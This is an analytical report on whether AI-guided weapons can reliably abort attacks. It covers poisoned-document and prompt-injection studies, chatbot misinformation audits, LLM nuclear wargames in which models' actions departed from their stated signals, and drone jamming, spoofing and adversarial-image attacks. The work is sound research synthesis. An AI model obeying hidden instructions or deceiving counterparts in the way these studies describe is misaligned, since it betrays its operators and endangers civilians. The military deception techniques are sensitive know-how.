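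Searching for articles, judging them and choosing an action can each fail, and an enemy needs to disrupt only one of these steps. The search program may return last week's article about failed talks and miss today's announcement. Given both a forged article and a genuine one, the model may rely on the forgery. Or it may judge the articles correctly but choose a different action from the one it chose an hour earlier on the same evidence. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole system succeeds about 86% of the time.

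### False documents in the collection

Researchers test the search step by writing false documents, mixing them into a large collection, and asking the questions they want the system to get wrong. PoisonedRAG (2024) is an early version of this test that later studies use for comparison. *CamoDocs* (2026) applies a newer method to several models, including the small commercial models GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers planted ten false documents for each question, for a total of 1,000 in each of three collections. These made up between 0.011% and 0.037% of a collection.

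That share is less reassuring than it sounds, because the model reads only the documents that the search program passes on. If the program passes on ten documents, ten forgeries that closely match the search could be all the model reads.

Human reviewers detect fewer of the fake documents made with the newest method. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), ten people with experience in language-processing research reviewed 600 documents, some genuine and some planted by different methods. They flagged 56.7% of the documents planted with the PoisonedRAG method but 14.7% of those planted with the newest one. The test was too small to show that the newest fakes pass for genuine text, and the reviewers rated them somewhat below genuine documents for qualities such as fluency.

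The same study found that the attack generally worked less well as the collection grew, because the planted documents competed with a larger number of genuine ones. NPR cites a similar result from Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich. In his working paper, AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce. A weapon would face a shortage of reliable sources in the first minutes after a ceasefire, before most newsrooms have published anything, and in waters where no reporter can work.

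*The Synthetic Web* (2026) used a small artificial internet, which let the researchers control what each search returned. When they put one plausible false article at the top of the results, accuracy collapsed in six leading language models, even though the models could search without limit and true articles were available. The models did little extra searching, and their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

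Poor calibration of this kind would undermine a rule under which a weapon aborts above a certain probability of a ceasefire. If the model reports 95% confidence in both true and forged ceasefire reports, neither a 20% nor a 90% threshold would separate them. The lack of extra searching would also matter more for a submersible that has gone back under water, with only the information it has already downloaded, than for a person at a desk who can check again in seconds.

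Systems that search separately may still rely on the same source, so their answers are not necessarily independent. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested research agents, which run many searches and write a report from what they find. On common topics such as finance, medicine and shopping, the agents kept drawing on the same pages from sites that users write themselves, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. Altering one frequently used page could make agents cite the new text and promote whatever its writer chose in response to many different questions. Simple automatic checks did not reliably catch the altered pages or the reports based on them. If a navy's twenty submersibles each searched the web for word of a ceasefire, all twenty might rely on one page, and their agreement would then be no stronger evidence than a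 single report.

### Why a list of trusted sources is not enough

*The SMeL Test* (2025) examined whether models can ignore a source when told to. The researchers gave each model one reliable and one unreliable source to summarise, and told it to ignore the unreliable one. None of the models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept the unreliable source out of every summary. Removing the bad source before the model sees it would avoid this failure, but someone would have to know in advance which sources are bad.

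*SWARM* (2026) is a collection of search results in several languages. People labelled each result according to whether it supported a Russian propaganda narrative. Some of these narratives also appeared in ordinary outlets that would not be on any blocklist, so the name of the outlet was a poor guide to what an article said.

Reading the article works better, but not perfectly. Language models with no special training in detecting propaganda did better than programs trained on labelled examples, though no system was reliably best in every language. The best balanced accuracy was 0.83 in English, 0.86 in Russian and 0.87 in Polish. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of propaganda caught and the share of other material correctly let through, so at 0.83 the two error rates average 17%.

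The owner could go further and accept reports only from a few official sites. That would block most forgeries, but also true reports that appeared elsewhere first. It would not protect against a hijacked account, such as the one that posted the false White House report in 2013.

### Instructions hidden in a document

A forged article works by making the model accept something false. Another attack, called indirect prompt injection, hides an instruction in the article so that the model follows the attacker instead of its owner. This can work because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and it may confuse the two.

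*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the largest measurement, a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The 0.5% rate applies to a single attempt, so the risk is higher when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 63%. The contestants made almost 600 attempts each on average. Their attempts were not independent, since people reuse what works, and some strategies carried over to 21 of the 41 scenarios and to several families of models.

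An enemy at sea might have a harder time than the contestants. If the weapon doesn't report back, the enemy cannot tell which attempts failed or why, and each attempt leaves text on a public page where the weapon's owner might find it. The enemy could, however, practise beforehand on a similar model that anyone can download. Attacks that work on one model don't always work on another. The contest's organisers published 95 that had worked against Qwen, a Chinese family of models, but not against any of the closed commercial models in the test. The organisers selected these attacks for their failure to transfer, so the number doesn't show how often practising on one model would help against another.

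The contest scenarios involved agents that write code, operate a computer or use other software tools. A model that reads news for a weapon could be much simpler, able only to answer "ceasefire" or "no ceasefire". An attacker would have fewer actions to hijack, but could still cause a false abort by making the model answer "ceasefire".

### How often chatbots repeat false news

Chatbots with web access are the closest everyday counterpart to a weapon that reads the news. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested six of them on 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. They asked about each story twice, once neutrally ("did this happen?") and once as if it were true ("why did this happen?"). On average the chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. For example, all six rejected the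 premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled.

An answer counted as a debunking only if it opened with a correct reply, examined the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions.

One failure shows why the strict scoring suits a weapon better than it suits a person. The testers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, but *Le Point* had never published the story. A pro-Russian network had spread a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI said only in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Software that relied on the opening line would have acted on the forgery,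 even though a patient reader would have seen the warning.

Search results seem to explain some of the failures. State-aligned sites appeared more often in the answers where Anthropic's Claude failed than in those where it succeeded. Ordinary search engines still left false stories unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, if an engine is counted as failing when every relevant link on its first page repeats the falsehood.

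NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false news claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. According to The Decoder, refusals to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same year as developers added web search. By subtraction, the chatbots rejected the false claim 51% of the time in 2024 and 65% in 2025. Among the questions they answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%, a smaller increase than the near doubling in the report's title.

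When a weapon's model refuses to answer, the default rule determines what happens, just as it would if the model had not responded. Removing the refusals would return about a third of those decisions to the model, which would get some right and some wrong. Whether that is an improvement depends on which kind of error does more harm and on how good the default rule was.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reported that later audits produced lower rates for the leading chatbots. Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026) reported that Chinese chatbots did badly on claims that favoured China.

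| Test | Chatbots | False claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2024 | 10 | News topics | 18% repeated, 31% unanswered |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 10 | News topics | 35% repeated, none unanswered |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 11 | 10 claims in the news | More than 28% repeated |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 6 | 15 stories from China, Iran and Russia | About 25% not debunked |
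| NewsGuard, published August 2026 | 7 Chinese | 10 pro-China claims | 53% not debunked |

The falling rates since 2025 do not prove that the chatbots have improved, because the tests used different claims, prompts, chatbots and scoring. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that the 2025 audit included neutral prompts, leading prompts and malicious prompts, which try to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A weapon's owner writes the prompts for its software, so the enemy cannot word them maliciously. Results for neutral prompts alone would therefore be the most useful guide, but the overall averages do not separate them.

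The enemy can, however, change what the search finds. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), a Moscow-based network published more than 3.6 million articles in a year, aiming to influence chatbot results more than human readers. A government at war that prepared forgeries for one question on one day could therefore achieve a higher rate than NewsGuard measures on ordinary propaganda.

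Language models can make factual errors even when no enemy is trying to deceive them. In a study by the company Forum AI, nearly 36% of four leading chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). NPR cites a paper from Washington University in St. Louis which found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. Most of those claims merely lacked a citation, and only a small fraction contained something invented. Even a small error could matter in a ceasefire notice. If a model correctly reports a ceasefire but moves its start from 5 am to 5 pm, the weapon has another 12 hours to attack.

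### True events that chatbots denied

NewsGuard's audits tested chatbots only on false claims, so a chatbot that denied every claim would have earned a perfect score. A weapon that relied on such a chatbot would also reject true reports of a ceasefire and keep attacking.

On a Saturday morning in January 2026, soon after the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the search service Perplexity, why it had happened. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* repeats Wired's account. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* recounts that it blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity also got the news wrong, while Claude and Gemini did not.

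ChatGPT probably answered from its training data without searching for anything newer. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) notes that these services can answer questions about breaking news, but that their makers may not have optimised them for it. The denial resembles Lieutenant Whittle's rejection of the San Francisco newspapers' reports in 1865, except that Whittle had read them. If ChatGPT never looked at any reports, better judgement of sources would not have helped, but a rule requiring it to search before answering might have.

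Requiring a model to search would not entirely remove the problem. A ceasefire, like the capture of a president, breaks with what a model has learned so far, and a model that weighs new reports against old text may discount the most important ones. The reasons it gives for discounting them would also sound sensible, because sensational headlines and false posts do surround such events.

Wired put one question to four services on one morning. The test shows that a widely used chatbot can deny a major event hours after it happened, but not how often this occurs. To measure both this error and the acceptance of false reports, testers would have to mix true and false reports of similar events, so that a model could not score well by accepting or rejecting nearly all of them.

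### The same crisis, different answers

Even with good information, a language model may give different answers to the same question. Developers usually set the model to select each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the selection is. At a temperature of zero, the model always selects the most likely word, which makes its answers nearly repeatable.

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), by Shrivastava and others, measured how consistently five language models gave military advice. The researchers repeatedly described the same crisis to each model, at the default temperature of 1.0, and asked for recommendations in the model's own words. They scored each pair of answers by how much they differed in meaning. All five models' answers varied between runs by far more than differences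 in wording could explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most.

Setting the temperature to zero does not solve this problem. Shrivastava and others found that rewording prompts without changing their meaning could, at temperature zero, shift most models' answers more than random word choice had. A weapon that relies on news reports would face similar variation, because outlets describe the same ceasefire in different words. The language of a prompt can also affect the answers. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models answered more positively about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English.

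The models answered more consistently when the researchers asked how to respond to a specific incident than when they asked about the crisis in general, because a specific incident has fewer sensible responses. This is a reason to ask a weapon's model whether a ceasefire is in force rather than what to do. The five models are now old, and none was asked a yes-or-no question, so their scores cannot be used as an error rate for a weapon.

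Small inconsistencies in a model's answers add up if the weapon queries the model repeatedly. Suppose a model reads a true ceasefire notice correctly 95% of the time, and the weapon queries it before each of ten possible attacks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one attack during the ceasefire is about 40%. Querying the model several times before each decision and taking the majority answer would reduce errors that come from random word choice, but not errors caused by a forged article, which misleads the model in the same way every time.

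Caulfield has found that when he asks a chatbot to look at the evidence again, its second answer is usually better. This is one expert's experience with research questions, and if the two answers differed, a weapon's software would still have to choose between them.

### How models read signals in simulated nuclear crises

Crisis simulations test the decision step over many turns, against an opponent who may be lying. Payne reports that Rivera and others found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Also in 2024, Lamparth and others compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models were significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

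Payne, of King's College London, ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a signal and an action. The signal was a public statement of what it would do, and the action did not have to match it. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

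| Model | Action matched signal | Action went further than signal | Action fell short of signal | Conditional threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 241 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 10 |

The averages hide how much Claude's reliability varied with the level of action. When it chose low-level actions, they matched its signals 84% of the time, but in the middle of the scale, where nuclear moves begin, it went further than its signal 70% of the time. Its opponents could see its recent signals and actions side by side, and they still failed to adjust. An enemy's honesty about small matters was poor evidence of its honesty about large ones. For the same reason, a low rate of fakes in peacetime is poor evidence of the rate in wartime.

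GPT-5.2 misled its opponents in a different way. In games without a deadline, it was restrained and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, partly because its opponents kept predicting restraint. In one game, Gemini wrote in its analysis that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but forecast only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then chose the step just below all-out nuclear war, and a simulated accident escalated it to all-out nuclear war.

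Payne had built such accidents into the game. At nuclear levels, an action had a 5% to 15% chance of turning into a more aggressive one, and only the side that suffered the accident knew it was unintended. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited the models to consider telling their opponents that an escalation had been a mistake, but none did. The opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate.

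Payne compares this to the human bias of explaining others' behaviour by their character and overlooking their circumstances. The models' inference was partly reasonable, because Claude went further than it had signalled so often at nuclear levels that a surprise from it was more likely to be deliberate than accidental. The result still points to a risk of missed aborts. In Leys's scenario, the sinking of the cruiser was an accident, and a model advising the Chinese government might well have read it as deliberate.

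The models also made 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), and the opponent de-escalated on its next turn after 77 (27%) of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats, so the figure mostly describes how opponents reacted to one model that often failed to follow through. Payne gives no rate of de-escalation for comparable turns without a threat, so the 27% can't show whether threats made de-escalation more likely.

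Eight of the 30 options were concessions, such as ceasing military activity and proposing a ceasefire, but no model chose any of the eight in any game. Of the results, this one matters most for a weapon that has to stop. The mildest action the models chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in 6.9% of their decisions.

### Objections and replies

The rules of Payne's game explain at least part of that last result. On each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and five points of territory won the game. A model that proposed a ceasefire while its opponent attacked would automatically have lost territory. In several scenarios, the models were also told that backing down would look weak. Payne suggests that training or a concern for reputation may have kept the models from conceding, but a player trying to win under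 these rules would have avoided concessions too.

Role-play raises a similar doubt, because the models were writing as characters and Payne's prompt described one leader as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. When Gemini wrote in that role that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool, it was partly repeating its instructions. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role, and that three models with identical prompts behaved very differently. This is good evidence that the prompt did not determine everything, but it could still have had a large effect, since a different prompt might have shifted all three models together.

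The evidence about deadlines has the same weakness. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, but the scenarios with deadlines also had more threatening storylines. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects. He also says that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding, and some of his smaller counts are inconsistent, such as the number of comeback victories, which he reports as 8 in one place and 12 in another. For weapons, the safest conclusion is that a model can behave very differently when the framing changes, so good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of good behaviour in another.

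None of these experiments involved a real weapon or put anyone in danger. This would be a serious objection if the subjects were human, because fear and responsibility change how people decide. A language model learns of danger only through the text it receives, so a realistic simulation is closer to the real task for a model than for a naval officer. This argument is weaker if models notice that they are being tested and behave differently.

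A military supplier might also argue that its model would be better than a public chatbot because it could train the model for one task, fix the question and choose the sources. Shrivastava's results suggest that fixing the question would help, while *SWARM* suggests that choosing the sources would help less than the supplier hopes. Some public services also have advantages that the weapon would lack, since they can search again at any moment and their makers can withdraw bad answers. Microsoft's search engine, for example, no longer shows an AI summary for the failed questions that NPR sent to the company.

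Finally, models change quickly. Payne expected newer versions to replace his three models soon, and results from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers have responded by repeating their tests. The contest on hidden instructions ran again in April, June, July and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests leading models on arms control scenarios as well as escalation. But reviewers flag a falling share of planted documents, which suggests that forgers are improving too. Public chatbots can keep pace through frequent updates, whereas a weapon may stay in storage for ten years with its original model and then receive reports that an enemy forged recently.

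## Deceived sensors and lost links in the field

In Ukraine, both sides routinely attack each other's radio links and satellite navigation, though no public report describes an army fooling a weapon with forged news. Most of the drones involved are not fully autonomous weapons. They steer or track by themselves but typically do not find, select and attack a target without a person, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. They still provide the best evidence of how enemy interference with the link affects an operator's power to stop an attack.

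### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming covers a signal with radio noise so that the receiver cannot pick it out. Spoofing imitates the signal so that the receiver processes false data as genuine. A receiver can usually detect that it has lost a signal, but it keeps operating normally when it is fed a good imitation.

Satellite navigation can be jammed, or spoofed with imitation signals, because the real signals come from about 20,000 km away and are very faint when they arrive. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so an imitation that arrives ten millionths of a second late makes a satellite seem 3 km farther away than it is. The same signals set the receiver's clock, so spoofing can also give a weapon the wrong time.

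| What the weapon receives | Effect of jamming | Effect of spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The weapon has to estimate where it is, and the error grows | It may attack outside its permitted area, or stop inside it |
| Time | Its own clock runs on and slowly drifts | A timer may run out early or late, or a ceasefire may seem not to have begun |
| Data link | No recall command arrives | A forged command arrives, and only authentication can catch it |

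An incorrect clock can also make a weapon reject a genuine recall command. Secure links commonly reject old messages so that an enemy cannot record a command and resend it later. If spoofing has moved the weapon's clock forward by an hour, a recall command sent a minute ago will look about an hour old, and the weapon may reject it.

In June 2017, about 20 ships in the Black Sea received satellite positions that placed them at an airport. The crews could see the error, but a drone with no other way to determine its position could not have detected it. Wilson and Donnelly, in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, point out that false signals can divert or crash a drone without the burst of noise that reveals a jammer.

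### From a lost link to a locked target

Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. Jamming can cut the video, the control link or both, and it has made thousands of drones crash, according to The Gaze, citing a Reuters report. An FPV drone without onboard guidance therefore has an accidental default rule that the attack ends when the drone loses its signal. A Russian unit could cause a false abort by switching on a jammer.

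Drone makers responded with terminal guidance, onboard software that steers the last stretch of the flight. The Kyiv Independent describes it as fairly standard on Ukrainian FPV drones. The pilot selects an object on the screen, such as a soldier, a bunker or a missile launcher, while the video still works. The software then follows that object in the camera image and steers towards it, even if the link fails. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes an intercepted video in which a Ukrainian drone loses its signal several times, waits for confirmation of a target and then locks on.

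Jamming used to end a drone's attack, but a drone with terminal guidance can continue to its target after losing the link, when the pilot can no longer stop it. Suppose a pilot locks on to a truck, and a moment later Russian soldiers step out from behind it with their hands raised. The pilot may be able to turn the drone away if the link still works, but if their own side's jamming has cut it, the pilot can't spare them.

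One such device is the TFL-1, a camera module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. It works over the last 400 to 500 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine, which cites the French newspaper *Le Monde*. At an assumed speed of 90 km/h, the drone covers that distance in 16 to 20 seconds. The LITAVR, a Ukrainian drone that intercepts other drones, can lock on from up to 2 km away, depending on the weather. Its pilot can still adjust the thrust or detonate the drone by remote control, as long as the link works.

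All of the first ten test launches with the TFL-1 hit their targets, according to RBC-Ukraine. A device with a true hit rate of 74% would also hit ten out of ten about one time in 20, so the TFL-1's true rate could be well below 100%. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) cites preliminary data from one brigade, in which The Fourth Law's modules, at about $70 each, raised the hit rate from 20% to 80%.

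A hit rate does not distinguish attacks that should have gone ahead from attacks that should have been aborted. In a hypothetical example, pilots launch 1,000 drones, and in 20 cases the reason for the attack disappears after the pilot has chosen the target and lost the link. About 4 of those 20 drones still hit if the hit rate is 20%, and about 16 if it is 80%. The number of hits that should have been aborted stays at about 4 only if better guidance also leads pilots to launch a quarter as many drones.

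Some soldiers have found the technology much less reliable. Bohdan, whose unit tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and performed badly against moving targets, such as a vehicle on uneven ground. But a soldier in the TFL-1 trials reported that the module could track a moving target from 400 metres. They may have used different products, and neither gave a count of successes and failures.

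Vitaliy Goncharuk, who runs the technology company A19Lab, told Euromaidan Press that Russia's simpler solution to jamming, attaching fibre-optic cables to its drones, had worked far better than AI. Video and commands travel through the cable instead of by radio, so radio jamming does not affect them. AI also defeats jamming, but only the cable lets the pilot watch the target and turn the drone away until just before impact, as long as the cable has not broken or run out.

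### Longer flights without a pilot

Terminal guidance spread to FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, according to the newsletter Trench Art. One longer-range model, the Hornet, communicates with its operator through Starlink. Steep dives and sharp manoeuvres can break that connection, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays a Business Insider interview with Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment. The link can therefore fail at the moment of attack even without jamming.

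Other drones can also navigate without a link. Some compare images from a downward-facing camera with stored satellite images. One such drone, made by KrattWorks, can either return home or fly on through the jamming until satellite navigation comes back, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*. Ukraine's special operations forces use medium-range strike drones with a similar backup, which takes over when weather, terrain or jamming cuts off the operator, according to Trench Art's *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (2026). Matching the terrain protects a drone from spoofed positions. It also lets the drone reach its target area when no recall command can get through.

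In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian air bases in trucks and, by its own account, hit 41 aircraft. It said that some drones lost their signal, used AI to follow a planned route, and armed their warheads automatically when they detected a target. If that is accurate, software carried out the last step of those attacks. But Zhluktenko told Business Insider that people remain closely involved in controlling every system now in use.

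In May 2025, Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that they say can strike on its own after an operator has chosen the target (Institute for the Study of War, 2025). In a more extreme case a year later, a Russian Molniya drone hit a Ukrainian facility without the usual antenna for operator control, according to *Russia’s Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered* (Litnarovych, 2026). Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said the drone carried only a camera and a computer.

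If Beskrestnov is right, nobody could have recalled that Molniya after launch, even without jamming. The evidence is one wreck and one official's interpretation. The missing antenna also does not show whether the software chose the target or flew to one a person had chosen beforehand. The danger from a single Molniya ends with its one flight, whereas Leys's submersibles could patrol for weeks.

| Control arrangement | What radio jamming does | Can the operator still stop the attack? |
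|---|---|---|
| Radio link only | The drone usually crashes or misses | No, but the attack has probably failed |
| Radio link and terminal guidance | The drone continues to the chosen target | Only while the link works |
| Fibre-optic cable | Nothing | Yes, until impact or until the cable breaks |
| No control link | Nothing | No |

A longer flight without a link gives errors more time to develop. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone sent 200 km on its own could make an error on the way and endanger friendly forces or civilians. He expects operators to keep guiding drones to the target area, where the drones could search for targets themselves if they lose contact. Such drones would be much closer to autonomous weapons than one that follows a truck its pilot has selected.

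AI-guided drones are becoming more common in the war, and jamming may lose its effect on them, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). If so, makers will have less reason to pay for a robust link, because the weapon will hit its target without one. The main thing it will lack is a way to receive a recall command.

### Abort functions in brochures

Makers of loitering munitions often advertise a way to call off an attack, for instance if a civilian enters the area. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) used public material to catalogue 24 models that at least 16 countries had acquired. Makers or other public sources describe most of them as having this "abort/wave-off" function.

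The Israeli Harop is a typical example. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, says the operator selects a target on live video and can abort the attack and attack again with the same weapon. All of this requires a working two-way data link during the dive. A maker can therefore truthfully advertise an abort function without saying how often it works under jamming. Bode and Watts could not establish from public sources when armies operate the Harop manually and when they let it run by itself. They also found at least eight models that makers or others describe as having some form of target recognition, and concluded that the weapons they studied appear to have a latent ability to find and strike targets without further human action.

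The Harpy, an older Israeli weapon still in service, can abort an attack without an operator. It circles for up to nine hours, searches for radar signals in frequency bands that its owner has set, and dives at a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy can break off the attack and return to circling. The enemy therefore controls the information that triggers the abort. A radar crew can save itself by switching off the radar, but it then stops monitoring the airspace, which may be most of what the attacker wanted. The Harpy can also attack again when the signal returns.

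Claims about smarter target recognition are often poorly supported. Many English-language accounts say the Russian KUB loitering weapon uses AI to classify targets in real time. Bode and Watts traced the claim to a manufacturer's fact sheet about a recognition system, but the fact sheet does not mention the KUB. Wilson and Donnelly repeat the claim but add that the KUB seems to work more like an ordinary satellite-guided weapon with simple image matching.

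### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known report of an autonomous attack on people concerns the Kargu-2, a 7 kg Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge. In 2021 a UN panel of experts described fighting in Libya the year before, in which forces allied with the Tripoli government pursued General Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel wrote that drones or autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted the troops down, and that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. Many news outlets treated this as the first time a machine had attacked people on its own.

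The panel's claim was narrower, and Bode and Watts note that it takes up one paragraph of a report of more than 500 pages. The panel did not say whether a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or whether any had been in autonomous mode during an attack. The head of STM, which makes the Kargu-2, said the weapon could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

STM's earlier advertising makes that denial harder to accept. In 2018 the company advertised the Kargu-2 with autonomous and manual modes and an autonomous "fire-and-forget" capability. After the UN report, it said that the operator was fully in charge of strikes, and it claimed autonomy only for navigation. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed its wording rather than the technology.

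The Libyan case is therefore reasonable evidence that a weapon on sale could attack without a link, though it is poor evidence that this happened. If the panel was right about the programming, operators could not have recalled those weapons once they were operating without a link. Retreating soldiers are still lawful targets, but some may want to surrender.

### Deceived target recognition

An enemy can also change what the weapon's sensors pick up without interfering with the link. During the Vietnam War, US aircraft dropped electronic detectors along jungle trails. Communist soldiers played recordings of vehicle noise beside the detectors, and American bombers attacked empty jungle.

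Modern target recognition often relies on a neural network, a program that learns from labelled images. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, describe adversarial attacks, which are slight changes to an image that make no important difference to a person but cause the network to misclassify it. A network combines thousands of pixels into one answer, so tiny changes to many of them can add up to a large change in the result. In experiments, networks classified altered pictures of school buses as ostriches and altered pictures of turtles as rifles.

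An enemy can seldom edit the image inside a weapon's computer, so tests on physical objects are more relevant. Researchers used a cheap projector to change the light on a stop sign, and a network read it as a 30 mph speed limit. In another test, stickers on a stop sign made a network read it as a 45 mph limit. But a road sign is flat and has a standard shape, while a tank's apparent size and angle change as a drone dives towards it, so a pattern that works from one angle may fail from another.

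Wilson and Donnelly write that adversaries now put such patterns on or near military equipment to hide it or make it look like something harmless. Their only source is a 2025 paper, which is weak support for a claim about battlefield practice.

Deceiving the sensor can cause a false abort or a missed one. If the software classifies a tank as a bus, the weapon aborts wrongly, which is what the tank's crew wants. If it classifies a bus as a tank, the weapon fails to abort when it should. A successful disguise can also harm civilians later. If tanks imitate the heat pattern of buses, the weapon's owner may add that pattern to the target list, which would make real buses targets.

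Target recognition can fail even when no enemy interferes with it. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn that a model's performance can drop sharply outside the conditions in which it was trained or tested. One of their examples is a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. A good hit rate in Ukraine is therefore weak evidence of how well the same software would perform in the Sahara.

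Amoroso and colleagues want a human operator as a fail-safe because a person would not make errors such as mistaking a bus for an ostrich. To fill this role, the operator needs a working link and accurate information about what the software is doing. In one study they cite, the system still classified a slightly altered image of a truck as a truck, but its explanation pointed to the cloudy sky behind it. An operator who checks such explanations could distrust a correct result or accept a wrong one.

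The terminal guidance on most FPV drones is probably immune to some of these tricks because it is so simple. According to the Kyiv Independent, it is mostly basic machine vision that follows whatever the pilot selected. Such software does not classify objects, so it cannot confuse a tank with a bus. But it also cannot recognize a white flag or a red cross, so protective signals have no effect on it, whether genuine or fake.

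### Why nobody has counted failed aborts

The reports from Ukraine are not all independent. UNIAN and HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* rely on the same interview with Zhluktenko, so on most points they count as one source. Ukrainian officials, Russian developers and companies selling modules all have reasons to exaggerate how well their weapons work. Armies also have good reason to keep failures secret, because these could show an enemy which kinds of interference succeed.

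No public source reports how often operators tried to abort an attack or how many of those attempts failed. Counting them would require a record of each attempt and what the weapon did next, but the weapon usually destroys its memory on impact, and the operator's video stops when the link fails. People who examine the site afterwards cannot tell whether the drone's pilot intended the hit or tried to stop it.

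## How fail-safe designs handle missing, late or conflicting information

In Ukraine, a drone can lose its link just when its pilot might want to turn it away. Designers therefore have to decide before launch what a weapon does when no message arrives. It can stop by default, attacking only while it has a current go signal from its own side, or continue by default, attacking until it receives a recall command. An enemy who knows which default the designers chose can exploit it.

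| Default rule | What blocking a signal achieves | What faking a signal achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Stop by default | No go signal arrives, so the weapon stops and its target escapes (false abort) | A forged go signal makes the weapon attack during a ceasefire, which helps anyone who wants the war to continue (missed abort) |
| Continue by default | No recall command arrives, so the weapon attacks during a ceasefire (missed abort) | A forged recall command stops the weapon, and its target escapes (false abort) |

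Neither default is safe against both blocking and faking. Authentication prevents faking as long as the keys stay secret, but it does not prevent blocking.

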